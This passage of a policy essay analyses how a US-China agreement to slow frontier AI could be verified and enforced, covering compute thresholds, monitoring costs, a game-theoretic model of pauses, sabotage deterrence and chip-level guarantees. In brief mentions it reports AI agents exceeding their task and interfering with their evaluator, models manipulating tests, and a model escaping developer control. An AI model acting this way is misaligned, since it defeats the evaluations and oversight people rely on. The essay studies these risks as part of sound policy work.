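Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who live at a data centre can count chips and watch cables without a new kind of processor. However, this replaces an engineering problem with the political problem of getting access, over which many earlier agreements failed.

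Chinese and Western researchers examined these options together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe how to turn general aims into specific claims that can be checked through oversight, proofs or monitoring infrastructure. They too say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

An incomplete system might still be worth having. In his study of nuclear verification, Baker observed that all the strongest systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, opened their intermediate-range missiles to inspection before their long-range forces. He recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could quickly extend if they became more worried.

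### The trouble with compute thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only if the dangerous models lie above it, and researchers don't agree on how much compute makes a model dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set an outright limit on training, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The Act relies on figures that developers report themselves.

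On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published figures that make high compute thresholds look much less useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

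Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ by itself could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible, although the disclosure also advertises the company's efficiency. Some researchers had earlier advised the EU to raise its own threshold to 10²⁶ to avoid covering too many ordinary models, and a single threshold cannot easily do that while still covering capable models trained with less compute.

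In an online discussion the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. This is a fair objection to reading too much into the disclosure, but it is less reassuring about the future, because better algorithms will lower that compute requirement too.

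The next table shows how long a training run would take at the chip speed assumed above.

| Operations | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 chips or more. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, a site just below that size would have to run for more than nine months, which gives spies and whistleblowers time to notice it. If the model takes 10²⁵ operations, the training run would last only about a month.

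Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in just over two years. On Ansari's timetable, chips that count their own operations would be widespread in five and a half years at the earliest. By then the same model would need less than a four-hundredth of the original compute.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring smaller companies, universities and more countries under monitoring. Scher and colleagues already propose to monitor any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, and no satellite could pick out a cluster that small.

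A training threshold can also miss abilities that models gain without a new training run. Daley points out that some models perform better when they do more computation while answering a question. He still defends monitoring training compute for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

### Observing capabilities directly

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss is a score of how well a model predicts text, which developers can measure when the first stage of its training is finished. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

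Kaplan replied that this score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests behind these scores were not identical, so small differences mean little. A limit on loss alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warned might bring its own safety risks.

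Testing the finished model is an alternative, but Scher and Thiergart identify several difficulties. Borland must be sure that Arden has submitted the model it actually uses, and Arden must be sure that Borland won't steal it during the test. The test also has to measure the right thing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. And a test can find a forbidden capability only after somebody has built it, whereas monitoring chips and electricity gives earlier warning.

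Anthropic proposes testing what models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, and also tracking how much of the work of developing new models AI is doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company planned to bring in outside evaluators with about as much internal access as its own risk teams. A company can choose which evaluators to invite, but under an agreement between rival states, an evaluator with that much access could learn most of what an intelligence service would want to know.

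A rule on research practices would need less access to models but more access to company records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job their chips run and publish audited figures for how much compute goes to each purpose. An agreement could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that their basic auditing method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

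The parties would also have to define which research counts as making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but that would leave no room for safety research. They therefore allow exceptions but count doubtful cases as capability research. Arms control negotiators faced a similar choice when they limited silos instead of missiles, but silos are easier to recognise than capability research.

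### When better monitoring means better spying

States might accept monitoring more readily if new technology made it more informative and less intrusive. Daley argues that the technology can also make monitoring more dangerous. Software that detects a forbidden training run in Arden's records might also reveal how often Arden's laboratories run experiments, how reliable its data centres are and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. Borland could combine the records with satellite images and job advertisements, and could store them until it had better software, so Arden has to consider what its records might reveal years later.

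Daley expects this to create a loop in which fear of spying leads Arden to release less data, and Borland becomes more doubtful and demands more access. If better monitoring makes openness risky enough for Arden, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that no agreement is possible.

An article in Lawfare explains that cryptography can let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. Borland might ask whether any training run in Arden's logs exceeded 10²⁵ operations and receive only a yes or no. The gate scanner developed for the INF Treaty followed the same principle and helped make an agreement possible. Better technology therefore need not start Daley's loop.

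Some of the tools already exist. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner while a program processes them. The Oxford initiative considers this adequate for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but thinks the most sensitive work would need serious investment in secure data centres. Methods that need less computation may reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one such way to prove that an operator ran a particular model correctly, but the proof reveals some information about the model.

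Yes-or-no answers can reveal more together than they do separately. If Borland asked one yes-or-no question a day about each of 50 data centres, it would have more than 18,000 answers after a year, and the pattern might show when Arden was preparing a new model. Daley therefore wants designers to test what a system reveals after many questions, and what it reveals when an adversary combines the answers with other information. The inspected state should also be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on, a requirement he calls "filterability".

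According to Daley, researchers have tested minimal disclosure on six narrow verification tasks. They showed that one can measure and reduce the unnecessary information a check reveals, but they have not shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state. No such system can restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Daley's loop is a prediction, since no two states have yet tried to monitor each other's AI development.

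Daley recommends that scientists from both sides test possible verification systems together before governments commit to negotiating positions. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, in a group that spent two decades working on methods the treaty later adopted. Daley thinks AI moves too fast for that and suggests short, repeated exercises, which could begin unofficially. There is some demand for them inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

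## Whether rivals could respond to an AI violation in time

Even a monitoring system that both governments trusted would help them only if it detected violations early enough for them to respond. Suppose Arden and Borland have agreed to stop developing more capable AI, and a secret programme would need eight months to give Arden a lead that Borland could never close. A system that finds every violation but takes nine months to do so would warn Borland too late. A system that misses four violations in ten but finds the rest within a month would give Borland at least seven months to respond to those it finds.

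For a slow build-up of missiles, Borland might prefer the first system, because even a year later it could still respond to a few extra launchers. AI could be different, because a small lead might grow if more capable models speed up the research that produces their successors. Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to be decisive.

### Why time runs out during a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how long two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, would want to keep up a pause in AI development. Once AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, both countries stop work on capabilities but continue safety research. Without the pause, they would race until AI surpassed human scientists in every field, which would take the leader 18 months at full speed.

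A follower that cheats draws on its own research and on what it can learn from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original six-month lag. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

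The 12 months shrink because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Two years into the pause, the follower has 16 times the compute it started with and can do research four times as fast. It would then catch the leader in 5.74 months, even though neither country's models have improved during the pause.

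A warning standard that works at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. If the follower cheated at the start, a warning ten months after the violation would be soon enough. If it cheated at month 12, it would overtake the leader in 8.61 months, so the same warning would come too late. A treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove this problem, but Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given.

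### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan gives each country 1 point for surviving and up to 4 for controlling advanced AI. Countries that pause together or race each other split the control equally. A catastrophe would wipe out all these points. Its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 points and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth

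0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 (T), mutual restraint 2.5 (R), a race 1 (P), and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6 (S). This is another prisoner's dilemma.

The two countries then choose how much monitoring to buy. Its intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme. If the other side has w months to respond, it learns of the violation in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and then resumes development. Cheating does not pay as long as

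R ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))P + e^(−mw)T,

which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, monitors would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme, but they would have a 32 per cent chance of exposing it within the 12 months. That chance is enough to deter a country that would fall from 2.5 points to 1.

Both countries must also find monitoring worthwhile. Monitoring takes 27m points from each, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

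| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Throughout the pause, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, but monitors have less and less time to detect it. Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, so by month 24 both countries would rather race, which is worth 1 point, than pay for the monitoring they need.

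Gan considers two ways to prolong the pause. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, and the parties verify this, the risk under the agreement falls by about a third and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause.

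### Which assumptions matter

These dates are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. Assigning a higher value to control makes the agreement shorter. If control were worth 10 points instead of 4, the same formulas would require a window of 8.7 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

The date when cooperation ends depends most on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. In Gan's main example, the leader can respond immediately by restarting work. A two-month delay would also bring the end of cooperation forward to month 10.9.

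The follower in the main example is also weak. Its own research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute could produce, and it depends on the leader for the rest of its progress. Gan also tested followers that do more of their own research. The first column below converts their research speed into compute, using Gan's assumption that speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
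|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

China's AI companies almost certainly do more of their own research than the follower in the first row, so the main example probably makes the prospects of a US–China agreement look better than they are. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement, at least at the start.

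Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the same calculation, the leader restarts when the pause ends and still finishes the race first. A sceptic could fairly object that a temporary lead is not worth cheating for unless the follower can use it at once, for instance in a cyberattack.

A more dangerous race makes a pause more valuable but the threat to resume racing less credible. Gan's game uses milder risks than the scenario behind it, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower win than resume racing, so its threat isn't credible for the first 6.1 months, until safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so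 little that the agreement would end within days. Governments therefore have to fear the race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would never resume it.

Even successful deterrence would leave the leader exposed to a rival that miscalculated. At the start of the pause, 51 per cent of attempted violations would succeed even under the most monitoring that either country would accept. This does no harm if the follower never tries, but a leader that doubted the follower's judgement might refuse to sign. Gan also leaves out false alarms, and counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it may expose. Including either would probably make an agreement harder to reach, though the prospect of renewing it repeatedly could make it easier.

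### Resuming development or cutting off chips

Governments could respond to a violation in four main ways.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Days to months | Good, if racing is better than waiting | Brings back the race |
| Restrict trade and chips | Months to years | Good, because governments already do it | Economic retaliation |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours to weeks, once planned | Doubtful between nuclear powers, except for covert action | War |
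| Chips that block forbidden work | Immediate | Good, if nobody can bypass them | Mistakes, and abuse by whoever sets the rules |

In Gan's model, a country responds to a violation by resuming development. The threat is believable because racing is worth 1 point and waiting only 0.6, and a government needs nobody's permission to carry it out. But a country can restart quickly only if it has kept its data centres running and its researchers together, and those same preparations would help it cheat. Resuming development also brings back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. In the scenario, a 36-month pause that holds leaves a 2.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 per cent for a race.

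Export restrictions mostly affect chips the violator has not yet received, and a programme that needs eight months can use chips it already has. Even restrictions imposed beforehand do little in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, which tighter security around algorithms might achieve, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

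A penalty already in force is also a weak threat. The United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington could instead offer chips as a reward for complying and stop supplying them after a violation. But every chip it delivered would shorten the time China needed for a breakout.

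### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster and riskier response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the prospect of sabotage should restrain every state. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then turn to cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres. They want states to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

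Sabotage requires no treaty or central enforcer. It slows the violator directly, so it could give rivals more time to respond when they had almost run out. Hendrycks and his co-authors present it partly as a description of what states would do anyway. That description is hard to dismiss, because a government that believed it was about to lose its independence would at least consider an attack.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which may come from a new algorithm. A state could miss a breakout or attack a harmless project. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which strengthens this objection.

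The nuclear comparison is also weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to come before a rival achieves AI dominance, which has no obvious threshold. A worried state therefore has a reason to strike early. The attack may only delay the rival, since bombing a data centre does not destroy a copy of the model stored elsewhere. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but a rival that never learns who attacked it, or why, will not know what to stop doing.

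The threat of attack would also make states less willing to accept monitoring, because a registry of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Iran has refused to discuss inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. A state that feared sabotage might spread its chips over many small, hidden sites, which satellites have trouble finding.

### Chips that block forbidden work

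The fastest response would need no decision at the time of the violation. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered AI chips with an added "guarantee processor" that could report what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the device, which would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

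The parties would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security features are probably not secure enough, and they mention long-standing speculation that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs did not match.

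Another suggestion is that each bloc make the secure enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in it could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance is below 10 per cent, and a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model. Sampling would therefore be one of several layers of checks.

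Such chips would move the enforcer's power to the people who control the design and the rules. Somebody also has to update the rules, because better algorithms will make any fixed compute limit too generous. If every major power has to approve a change, any one of them can block it, as permanent members can in the Security Council. If a large majority is enough, the outvoted states depend on their rivals for permission to run their own computers. Aarne and Petrie discuss both arrangements and a basic set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights.

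A violator could still use older chips or secretly make new ones. Aarne and Petrie rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies to discover this, and assume the threat of retaliation will then deter it. So the chips could enforce the rules quickly inside registered data centres, but governments would still have to punish anyone who evaded the system.

### Compelling companies and compelling governments

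Private companies do most frontier AI development, and governments can compel them by sending in inspectors, demanding records, blocking releases, fining companies or prosecuting their managers. An international agreement could use these powers, with each government enforcing the rules on its own companies and checking that the other does the same. China's closure of its illegal CFC-11 factories worked this way.

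The United States has no law designed for this yet. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in early December 2026 by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would do little about models that a company used only internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

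Domestic rules like these would make an American promise more believable, because the US government could hold its companies to it. They would not help if the government itself ordered the violation. A regulator that answers to a government is unlikely to expose that government's secret programme, and no outside authority can compel the United States or China to shut one down.

Restraining only domestic companies can increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader, considered alone, from 75 to 65 per cent. But with the follower racing, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late in the race and the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Under a different rule, the leader puts 5 per cent of its compute into capability research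 and 25 per cent into safety throughout. The global risk is then 41 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, and 86 per cent if it does not.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for "pacing the frontier". He wanted action within companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including in China (Wagman, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). He cited the growing use of AI to develop AI and an incident in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

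Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the worldwide part could work without trust. The United States and China disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself or help cause a biological disaster. They could agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or models trying to manipulate their tests in more sophisticated ways. Specified kinds of development would slow or stop when these signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

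Governments would have more time to respond if they acted on early signs instead of waiting for the dangerous capability itself. But those signs would appear first inside a company's own laboratory, and a government that wanted to continue could hide them or dispute their meaning. Wagman's proposal therefore depends on evaluators with very good access and a penalty that Washington and Beijing would both fear. She also grants that people have had reason to ask whether companies calling for a slowdown are protecting their own position, though she finds that motive harder to believe after the events of September.

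### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on AI when President Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that they left chip export controls out of the talks. Excluding export controls probably made progress easier, but it also set aside the main thing Washington could offer or withhold.

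Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the governments will set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The American text is almost the same, except that it uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" and describes the dialogue as already established.

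Neither text limits what either country may develop. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and are not arms control. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

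By that standard the incident channel could be useful. If an American model escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick message could prevent a mistaken response. A party could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, as the Cold War commissions did about silos. But each government decides what to report. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

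Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). These topics are closer to the substance of a safety agreement, but they are only an agenda.

According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

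Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break a rule about all military decisions but might be allowed under a rule about major actions. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can see whether delegations meet, and each government can test whether the other answers the incident channel, but neither can tell whether the other has reported every serious incident. To check the military promise, inspectors would need access to command systems that both armed forces guard closely. Even with that access, they would need to study the timing of approvals to distinguish an officer who considers each recommendation before approving it from one who approves them all within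 seconds.

The mistrust extends beyond military AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, mention accusations of AI theft and rivalry over the best models, though the experts they cite see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. A sceptic can reasonably say that the two governments have so far accepted only commitments that require them to give up nothing. Nuclear talks also began with modest steps, but SALT I at least limited each side's launchers, which the other side could count.
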